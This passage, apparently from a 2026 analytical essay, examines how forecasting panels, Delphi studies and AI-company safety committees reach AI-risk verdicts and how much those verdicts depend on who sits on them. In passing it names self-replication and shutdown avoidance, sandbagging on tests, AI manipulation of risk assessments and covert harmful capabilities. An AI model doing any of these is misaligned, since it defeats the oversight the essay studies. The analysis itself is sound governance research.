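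The second answer isn't necessarily better, because some people just chose the lowest probability in the list of examples. People who had thought about AI risk for years would probably be less suggestible. Still, two panels given different examples might disagree for reasons unrelated to their members or discussion.

#### Accuracy by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

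Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Superforecasters gave the actual result an average probability of 9.7% across this and three other AI benchmarks, and experts gave it 24.6%. Comparing the two groups' forecasts in 2022 would have shown that they disagreed about the pace of progress, but not that both underestimated it.

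Persuasion achieved little, but combining forecasts helped. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. But individuals did no better than they would have by simply predicting no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen.

The follow-up found no link between people's accuracy on these questions so far and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so their accuracy can't yet settle whether 0.38% or 3% is nearer the truth.

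### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held a more intensive discussion of AI alone. It recruited 11 people who thought AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were much more worried. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The worried participants were all experts, found through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

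The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking online and on video calls. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't why their forecasts changed.

Unlike the liberal and conservative groups in Colorado, these two groups didn't move further apart, but they were talking to each other, while the Colorado groups met separately. The remaining gap shows that a large composition effect can last through eight weeks of discussion almost intact. It doesn't measure how far ordinary panels would differ, because the institute had chosen people for their opposing views.

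The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried participants gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been disastrous for other species. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. People bring these habits of thought to a panel, and sharing test results may not change them much.

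The gap was much smaller when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median sceptic did not expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045.

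#### Why evidence by 2030 might not settle it

The institute asked participants to find "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts for 2100. One was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a conclusion would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

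A small calculation shows why such a question can matter a lot and still be unlikely to resolve the dispute. If a sceptic's current estimate is consistent, it must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each answer, weighted by how likely each answer is:

0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × (estimate after a no).

The sceptic, who starts at 0.10%, thinks there is a 1% chance of a yes, which would raise their estimate tenfold, and a 99% chance that years of waiting will end in a no, which would lower it to 0.09%. By the institute's measure, one of the best cruxes was expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the median members of the two groups.

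Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. If a trusted colleague becomes more worried after studying new evidence, her change of mind is some indication of how strong that evidence is. But she may have changed her mind only after hearing that someone else had, which is how herding begins. Nine members of a group might report that they had updated when new evidence had persuaded only two.

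### One sceptic more or fewer

If each member of a nine-person panel held one of this project's two final medians, 0.12% or 20%, and nobody persuaded anyone, the panel's result would depend only on who was on it and how the chair combined their answers.

| Sceptics (0.12%) | Worried members (20%) | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.12% | 6.7% | 0.66% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.12% | 9.0% | 1.2% |
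| 4 | 5 | 20% | 11.2% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 6 | 20% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The arithmetic mean adds up the nine probabilities and divides by nine. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the ninth root, so it treats a rise from 0.1% to 1% as equal to a rise from 1% to 10%. With five sceptics, it is

(0.12⁵ × 20⁴)^(1/9) = 1.2.

Replacing one sceptic with one worried member multiplies the panel's median by 167, but raises its arithmetic mean by only 2.2 points and multiplies its geometric mean by about 1.8. The median is popular because a lone extreme answer barely affects it, but it is very unstable when a panel splits into two camps of nearly equal size.

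Replacing a single panel member can change a decision even if the panel's estimates are combined with an arithmetic or geometric mean instead of the median. If a company acted when the panel's estimate passed 10%, replacing one sceptic with a worried member would change its decision under both the median and the arithmetic mean. With a threshold of 2%, the same replacement would change the decision under both the median and the geometric mean. Even with the same panel of five sceptics and four worried members, the estimate ranges from 0.12% to 9.0% depending on the method.

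If a company drew two such panels at random from a large profession in which the camps were equally common, their medians would fall in opposite camps half the time. If 60% of the profession were sceptics, this would happen 39% of the time with panels of nine and 26% with panels of 25. Real panels usually include people with intermediate views, which would make the median vary less from panel to panel. A company can also publish all nine numbers, so that readers can see whether a median of 0.12% came from nine sceptics or from five.

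Discussion could hide the split. If the majority on each panel persuaded the minority, one panel would unanimously say 0.12% and the other 20%.

### A Delphi study of 272 experts

The judgments of larger groups depend less on the choice of any one member. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of one another's answers before revising their own.

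For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or rights. The experts gave catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities an average probability of 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) if governments and companies carried on as they were. The average fell to 12% in a scenario with practical, cost-effective safety measures.

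#### Who answered

Saeri and colleagues recruited participants through email invitations, referrals from other participants, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The researchers could track responses to the email invitations and referrals, and 163 of these 826 (20%) led to a completed survey.

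Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who worry about AI may be more willing to spend time on a survey about its risks. The experts also chose which risks they knew enough about to rate, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. Someone who studies dangerous capabilities for a living may understand them better than others do, but may also have chosen that career because they were already worried.

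A separate question let all the experts choose their three greatest concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth, while the people who rated its severity had ranked it 20th. The questions differed, so the gap may reflect what people meant by "concern" as well as who was answering.

#### What the confidence interval covers

Saeri and colleagues calculated their interval with a bootstrap, the resampling method that McGuire used to test how much earthquake estimates depended on particular experts. The interval shows how much the result would vary if the experts were independent draws from a larger population of similar people.

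The experts' final answers weren't fully independent, since between rounds they saw graphs of everyone's answers and read one another's comments, in full and in summary. If a vivid early comment about cyberweapons raised everyone's estimate by 5 points, resampling the final answers wouldn't reveal it, because every resampled group would consist of people who had read that comment. A different set of 272 experts might have read a vivid comment about why such attacks usually fail, and given lower estimates.

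Resampling the visitors to one "world" of the artificial music market would likewise have made its hits look well established, even though the same songs sometimes failed in other worlds.

The possible size of the error depends on the correlation ρ that this shared influence creates between any two experts' answers. With n experts,

actual standard error / bootstrap standard error = √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / (1 − ρ)].

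The bootstrap uses only the differences between experts, so it misses anything that shifts all their answers together. If 100 people rated dangerous capabilities and the correlation between their ratings was 0.05, the actual standard error would be 2.5 times the calculated one, and an interval of 16.9% to 26.4% would widen to roughly 10% to 33%. At a correlation of 0.01, it would be about 15% to 28%. These correlations are hypothetical, since we can't estimate from a single group how much the result would change if the exercise were rerun.

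Feedback between rounds can also narrow the interval by making the experts' answers more alike, even if nobody has learned anything new.

The large number of experts also makes the average look steadier than a safety committee's would be. The published interval implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 14 to 31 points between individual experts, depending on how many rated this risk. If a company drew panels of nine at random from these experts, the panels' averages would have a standard deviation of about 5 to 10 points even if the members never spoke to each other, so one panel could easily average 15% and another 30%.

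#### What the answers by round could show

Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, including the first-round answers, which the experts gave before seeing anyone else's. Bootstrapping those answers would give an interval unaffected by the study's feedback, though it would still reflect recruitment and the experts' existing knowledge of one another's work. Comparing this interval with the final one would show how much of the apparent precision came after the feedback.

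Tracking only the 214 of 272 experts who completed all three rounds would also help show whether the average moved because experts changed their minds or because some dropped out. If it moved only because more worried or less worried experts left, the average among those 214 would change little.

Researchers could also draw thousands of imaginary panels of nine from the first-round answers and see how often their averages fell on opposite sides of a threshold such as 10% or 20%. This would measure the effect of panel composition but not of discussion, because all the experts received feedback from the same group. To measure the effect of discussion, the organisers would have needed to divide the experts at random into several groups and show each group only its own members' answers.

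Small changes between rounds would be hard to interpret. The researchers filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. An expert who kept an answer of 20% may have considered the comments and rejected them, or may not have read them.

### A panel that answers again

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey that follows AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for three years. Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, researchers can distinguish changes in opinion from changes in the panel's membership.

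In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI would affect society by 2040. On the question's scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

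The gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17, although nobody had put them in teams to persuade each other. Both groups had seen nine more months of AI progress, and such evidence may narrow the gap between panels more than argument. Participants could also have read the institute's published results from earlier surveys, so some of the change may come from following other people's forecasts.

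Individual answers changed more than the averages did. About 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one point, and 11% lowered theirs by as much. If most of those who raised their answers had been on one small panel and most of those who lowered them on another, the two panels would have reported opposite trends.

Superforecasters no longer consistently expect slower AI progress than experts do. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Both groups predicted that AI would manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

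#### Separating progress from danger

People can disagree about AI risk because they expect different rates of progress or because they disagree about how dangerous a given rate would be. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) separated these two causes by asking about specific scenarios for AI progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid.

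Suppose, for simplicity, that AI progress will be either rapid or slow, and that every member of two panels puts the risk at 10% if it is rapid and 2% if it is slow. A panel that gives rapid progress a 20% chance should report an overall risk of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%, and one that gives it a 60% chance should report 6.8%. The panels would appear to disagree about how dangerous AI is, when they disagree only about how fast it will improve. A safety committee could likewise ask separately how capable a model is and how much harm that level of capability would cause.

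#### Comparing the panel with the Delphi study

The institute also asked for the probability of an event by 2050 in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. Experts gave a median of 62% and superforecasters 70%. Both groups thought such an event, if it occurred, had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives rough probabilities of 16% and 18% for an event by 2031.

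Those numbers are lower than the Delphi experts' 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone, even though the Delphi study required a million deaths instead of 50. The financial threshold was the same, but the Delphi experts could also count damage to democracy, rights or privacy, which may explain part of the difference.

The 21.5% is also a mean, while the institute's figures are medians, which a few very high answers affect much less. The results of the two exercises may therefore be closer than they look. Without the individual answers, readers could easily mistake the effect of using different statistics for disagreement between the two groups of experts.

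#### Questions about the panel itself

In some questions, the institute asks what panel members will believe. One such question was how many members would choose a scenario of slow, moderate or rapid progress, and its first report treated the forecasts as the probabilities of those scenarios. The institute revised the report after readers pointed out the mistake.

People can forecast that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" for very different reasons. One person may be certain that the panel will split this way. Another may think there is a 23% chance of progress so obvious that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise almost no one will.

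The institute's forecasts of artificial general intelligence also depend on its panel. It asked when more than half the members would agree that a commercial system could outperform nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a reasonable cost. Experts gave a median year of 2050, assuming it happened this century. If 52% of one panel but only 48% of another thought that such a system existed, the forecast would come true only with the first panel. Structured elicitation rules and language-model forecasters may change how people arrive at their answers, but whether the forecast came true would still depend on who was on the panel.

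## Safety committees inside AI companies

The members of an AI company's safety committee work together every day, judge a file prepared by other colleagues, and know that a product launch may depend on their answer. None of the forecasting panels worked under all these conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a framework for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The frameworks cover tests and safeguards in detail but contain much less about how people weigh the results and decide.

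### Who decides

OpenAI runs automated tests on each model that the *Preparedness Framework* covers and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can judge whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by outsiders. OpenAI describes the determination as partly a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, appoints the group's members for renewable one-year terms and appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership then decides for the company, and can do so without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

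Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. Together they make the "ultimate determination", and the policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies already create. This process applies to Risk Reports, not to the system cards in which Anthropic announces many of its verdicts on new models.

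Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to the models Google DeepMind builds, says an "appropriate governance function" decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, but it names no committee. Its governance section is one paragraph long and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the section "thin". In a separate update on its AI work, Google (2026) says a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. This forum may be the unnamed governance function. The update also describes an AGI Futures Council that includes senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

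| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the case | Not stated | Internal experts | Not stated |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff, usually some outsiders | Internal and external experts "as needed" |
| Who decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unnamed "governance function" |
| Who chooses the advisers | Leadership | Not stated | Not stated |
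| Votes or members' first opinions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Written disagreement | Not mentioned | Staff comments go to the deciders and the board | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's framework doesn't give the size of the Safety Advisory Group or name its members. The company commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Anthropic preserves more of the disagreement, because written criticism reaches the people who decide, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted final report. But its policy doesn't commit the company to publishing that criticism. None of the three frameworks requires members to write down their own estimates before they talk, so even the companies may be unable to tell how much a judgment depends on who the members are and how much on their discussion.

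### Three verdicts that tests did not settle

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as a precaution, without having determined that the model had reached the threshold that required them. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed a model to stay under the lower standard only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The stricter safeguards therefore applied if the experts couldn't show that Opus 4 was well short of dangerous, even if they didn't agree that it was dangerous. They still had to judge how far was sufficient.

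OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on the web. It treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". According to the same document, poor results on some tests can help to show that a model is below a threshold, but good results do not necessarily mean that the model has reached it. When a model does well on such tests, the committee decides whether to treat it as over the threshold.

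The best-documented case from 2026 is Astra, an OpenAI model with strong hacking skills. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the higher of its two levels. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, from a few days of internal evaluations and some "expert assessments". The announcement doesn't give the number of experts, mention whether they agreed, or refer to the Safety Advisory Group.

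Over the next few weeks, OpenAI ran more tests. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI responded by strengthening safeguards rather than keeping the model private. It released Astra two days after the report, along with a *Safety overview* (2026).

### Where judgment entered

The committee first chooses which risks to consider. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the company's threat models, which describe how an AI system could lead to severe harm, and later judges AI systems against them. A second committee that received only the finished Capabilities Report would still be relying on the first committee's choice of threat models. The three companies' thresholds for automated AI research show how much such choices can differ.

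| Threshold | What a model must do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or plausibly be a large part of the reason that AI progress has doubled in speed |
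| Google, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |
| Google, automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

If AI doubled the speed of progress, it would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, although OpenAI's committee could still decide that the model was a superhuman research scientist. Google's reviewers would have to decide whether a doubling is "substantial". Three panels could agree on every fact about a model and still give different verdicts because they work for different companies. Anthropic acknowledges a related difficulty in its policy: one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be "very different from another's".

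The second choice is how to read the threshold. One of the two ways for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A committee has to decide how many systems are "many", how well protected a "hardened" one must be, and whether a test environment is close enough to the real world. When OpenAI announced its final verdict on Astra, it described the level more loosely, as finding and exploiting flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That wording was probably a simplification for general readers, but a model that needed a person to approve its plan once could meet it and still fall short of the original threshold.

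Outsiders also read these thresholds differently. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague" and said the Critical one sounded extremely high.

A committee's judgment also depends on the baseline it uses. OpenAI's High threshold in biology compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A committee that mistakenly compared a new model with last year's would find much less extra help. Precise definitions reduce this problem, and Anthropic supplies several. For example, it specifies that the world-leading specialists a model might replace number in the hundreds, and that the weapons could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

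Reviewers must also decide how to treat a borderline result. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels. If a model sets off an alert but reviewers judge that it is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, they may move the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the alert came from an easy test, but another group could treat the same alert as the warning it was meant to be. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

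Safety committees still have to use judgment after they have rated a model's risk. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to the development of a model with Critical cyber capability until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Some work on Astra met the new security requirements, but a significant number of other tasks remained paused. Whether this amounted to the required halt depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold and whether the new requirements met a Critical standard. A stricter committee might have stopped all work on Astra.

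At Anthropic, a risk verdict now has fewer automatic consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't commit to following if other companies don't.

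### What a precautionary rule changes

Treating a model as dangerous when nobody can rule out that it is dangerous is a sensible response to weak evidence. Even if any careful committee would have some doubts, the choice of committee may still matter, depending on how common those doubts are and how many members must have them for the model to be treated as dangerous.

Suppose a company draws two committees of nine at random from a large pool of qualified experts. Each expert either can or can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, and nobody changes their mind in the meeting. The table gives the chance that the two committees reach opposite verdicts.

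| Experts who can't rule it out | One doubter is enough | A majority must doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 8% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 50% |

If half the experts have doubts, nearly every committee includes at least one doubter, so the precautionary rule gives almost the same answer every time. If only a tenth have doubts, about four committees in ten will have no doubter, and the verdict is close to a coin toss. The precautionary rule is better at catching dangerous models, but membership still matters a great deal when only a few specialists see the problem. The companies' frameworks don't specify how many doubters are enough. At OpenAI, a lone doubter would have to persuade the chair.

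### How likely a second committee would be to agree

The experiments and records from other fields give several reasons to expect safety committees to disagree when a risk is near a threshold, but the companies publish too little for anyone to estimate by how much.

OpenAI wants its Safety Advisory Group to have "a diversity of perspectives", but all its members are leaders at the company. Shared professional habits alone can shift a panel's verdict, as when a panel of eye surgeons found almost no overuse of an operation they perform themselves. Colleagues may also have influenced one another long before they meet as a committee. If they tend to make the same errors, nine colleagues can be only as informative as a much smaller number of independent judges. Two committees from the same company might well agree because they share errors, so their agreement would be less reassuring than agreement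 between committees with different backgrounds.

Events can also sway everyone at a company in the same direction. OpenAI reached its first verdict on Astra soon after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra had no part in the incident, but any committee at OpenAI that August would have had the incident in mind. A second internal committee might have been just as cautious that month, and both might have been less cautious in June.

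Seniority is built into OpenAI's process, since leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group members who advise it, and the chair can settle a split. In the models of discussion, an influential chair or first speaker can greatly reduce the number of independent opinions behind a verdict. The FDA removed one source of this influence when it made its advisers vote simultaneously. OpenAI has no rule in its framework about who speaks first, but it does expect the chair to rotate. If the company kept members' private ratings, it could check whether verdicts on similar evidence changed when the chair did.

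At Anthropic, the draft report may influence reviewers the way the first speaker influences a group. Staff who review it see its authors' conclusion along with the evidence, and they know that the authors are the company's experts. Anthropic counters this by asking reviewers to look for weak methods and missing evidence. Their comments also go to the people making the decision, who can then consider a good objection even if the authors reject it. Reviewers could judge more independently if they saw the evidence before the conclusion.

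The people who judge a model usually all rely on the same evidence. In the ammonia-plant exercise, every team analysed the same unrealistically short pipe because the organisers had fixed its length. A safety file can mislead all its readers in the same way if a test was too easy or the model deliberately did badly. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates a more serious version, in which AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might manipulate it. A second committee with the same file wouldn't notice the manipulation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Better files should help every committee, but they don't show how differently two committees would read them.

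Deadlines make it more likely that a committee will miss what only one member knows. In the earlier example, three reviewers each knew alarming facts that the others didn't. When each had a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they knew, they heard about as many alarming facts as reassuring ones. If a shorter meeting halves that chance to 20%, they will hear an average of 1.5 reassuring facts and 1.2 alarming ones, so the evidence will sound slightly reassuring even though the alarming facts outnumber the others two to one. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for urgent cases, and its first decision on Astra took only days. In that case, speed led to a cautious decision that the company could relax later, but a hurried decision that a model is safe enough to release is harder to reverse.

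### Conflict of interest is a separate problem

Risk judgments would depend on the panel even if no member stood to gain or lose from the verdict. Employees on a safety committee may have such a conflict of interest because they own shares in the company, want their project to succeed, or depend for promotion on people who want to launch. Employees can also have an incentive to rate a risk as high, for example if a high rating would bring a safety team more staff.

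A second internal committee would help measure panel dependence, but it would have the same conflict of interest as the first. Suppose two committees inside a company put the risk of serious misuse at 18% and 22%, and two outside panels with the same evidence put it at 28% and 32%. The small gap within each pair suggests that it matters little which insiders or which outsiders the company asks. The 10-point gap between the pairs' averages suggests that being an insider matters, either because of incentives or something else insiders have in common, such as knowing the model better. With only one panel of each kind, a 10-point gap could come from insider status or from the particular people on each panel.

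Anthropic sets a strict test of independence for outside reviewers. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. An internal committee could not pass this test, however carefully its members reasoned.

Conflict of interest also makes it riskier to rely on one file. In the model of experts with agendas, a second expert with the same agenda and the same information adds nothing, because both withhold the same facts. A second committee of employees may also add nothing if the staff who ran the tests would all prefer a launch. Anthropic's anonymous reporting channel and its limits on non-disparagement agreements address this problem more directly than a second committee would. Since April, according to the policy's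 change log, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for an outside review.

### Disagreement among employees

A company's official verdict can hide a lot of internal disagreement. In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Insiders also debated whether to use future frontier models only inside the companies. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

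OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

The report is good evidence that qualified people in these companies disagree, but it can't show how many are on each side. People who are worried have more reason to talk to a journalist, and "many" could mean a small share of a large workforce. The employees were also answering a broader question than the one a safety committee answers. Someone can agree that a model is below a threshold and still oppose its release, or think the threshold is set at the wrong level.

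Disagreement about AI risk makes the choice of committee members more important. If the staff qualified to judge a model were split into two camps, a committee's verdict could depend on how many members came from each. At OpenAI, leadership chooses the members. Leadership could choose a fair mix, but outsiders have no way to check.

Anthropic could measure the disagreement with fairly little effort, because at least 200 employees already receive its unredacted Risk Reports. The company could show them the evidence and ask each for a private estimate before revealing the conclusion. It could then draw imaginary committees from their answers, as researchers could with the Delphi study's first round, and count how often the verdict changed. The result would apply only to people who work at Anthropic.

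### The case for a single committee

Companies have good reasons to let one group judge risk. OpenAI tightened its security within a day of deciding that it could not rule out a Critical capability. If two committees had needed to settle a disagreement first, Astra might have kept running under weaker controls. The evidence can also be dangerous to share, since a file on weapons or unknown software flaws could help an attacker. Few people know enough to judge it, and some of that expertise exists only at the company that built the model. Google, for instance, may judge automated research partly by how much AI has sped up its own work, which outsiders can't easily observe.

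Clear responsibility matters most if something goes wrong. When the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both sign a decision, neither can blame a committee. If a company had two committees and they disagreed, it could follow the more convenient one and use that committee's advice as an excuse. Budnitz's committee on earthquake hazards listed unclear responsibility for the final estimate among the faults of earlier studies, and its own method put one party in charge.

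These are strong arguments against giving a second committee the power to decide, but weaker ones against asking for its opinion. A second opinion need not delay anything, because both groups can read the same file at the same time and the first group's precautions can take effect while the second is still working. At Anthropic, a second group chosen from the employees who already see the unredacted report wouldn't add to the risk of a leak.

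A shortage of experts also need not prevent a company from running two committees. If ten experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a committee of all ten is as reliable as 2.7 independent judges, and a committee of five is as reliable as 2.3. Splitting the ten into two committees would therefore make each only slightly less reliable than the full group, and the company could still average all ten opinions afterwards. The calculation doesn't cover knowledge that only one person has. If the company employs a single virologist, one committee will have to do without her, or she will have to brief both.

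OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published a duplicate internal review, in which a second committee judges the same evidence without knowing the first one's verdict. Their frameworks don't require one. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but it would be reviewing one that leadership had already made. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. A first duplicate review could use an old case. For example, Anthropic could give the 2025 file on Claude Opus 4 to two groups of newer employees who took no part in the decision, have each member write down an estimate before and after discussion, and publish the difference between the groups' final estimates.

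## Outside evaluators and expert panels on AI

A second opinion adds most when the reviewer knows something that isn't in the company's report. Outside reviewers usually own no shares in the company and have no stake in the launch, so their agreement seems worth more than that of a second internal committee. But if they read only the company's report, faulty tests can mislead them as easily as they would the committee.

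### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe from very low in February to low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misaligned models pursue aims their developers didn't intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to carry out harmful plans unnoticed. Three more are about alignment, including the claim that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. Another two are that safeguards would probably limit the harm from a misaligned model. The last two justify the choice of threat models and address models that someone has deliberately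 corrupted.

METR published its review of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

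The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but did not alter their conclusions. The internal version contained examples that the public one leaves out, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who reviewed only the public version might have been more reassured.

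METR's doubt about the methods limits how much readers can learn from the rating. Suppose the methods rate 95% of low-risk models "low", but also half of higher-risk models. A "low" rating then multiplies the odds that a model's risk is low by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, so a reader who was 80% sure the risk was low becomes 88% sure. If the methods instead rate 80% of higher-risk models "low", the same reader becomes only 83% sure. A reviewer who has only the report can spot a bad inference in it but can't find misalignment that the tests missed.

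METR also knew about the models from testing Mythos 5 itself before release. In June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged it probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR relied partly on information from Anthropic. Succeeding at software tasks is also different from being able to cause harm unnoticed. Still, METR's agreement may depend on the models' capabilities being limited, which may be getting harder to demonstrate.

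### The same verdict for different reasons

Two reviewers can agree about one model and disagree sharply about the next. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing one, misaligned, and able to get past the safeguards. Each reviewer estimates the probability of each condition, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies the three. The figures are invented and aren't estimates by Anthropic or METR.

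| Reviewer and model | Capable enough | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Risk |
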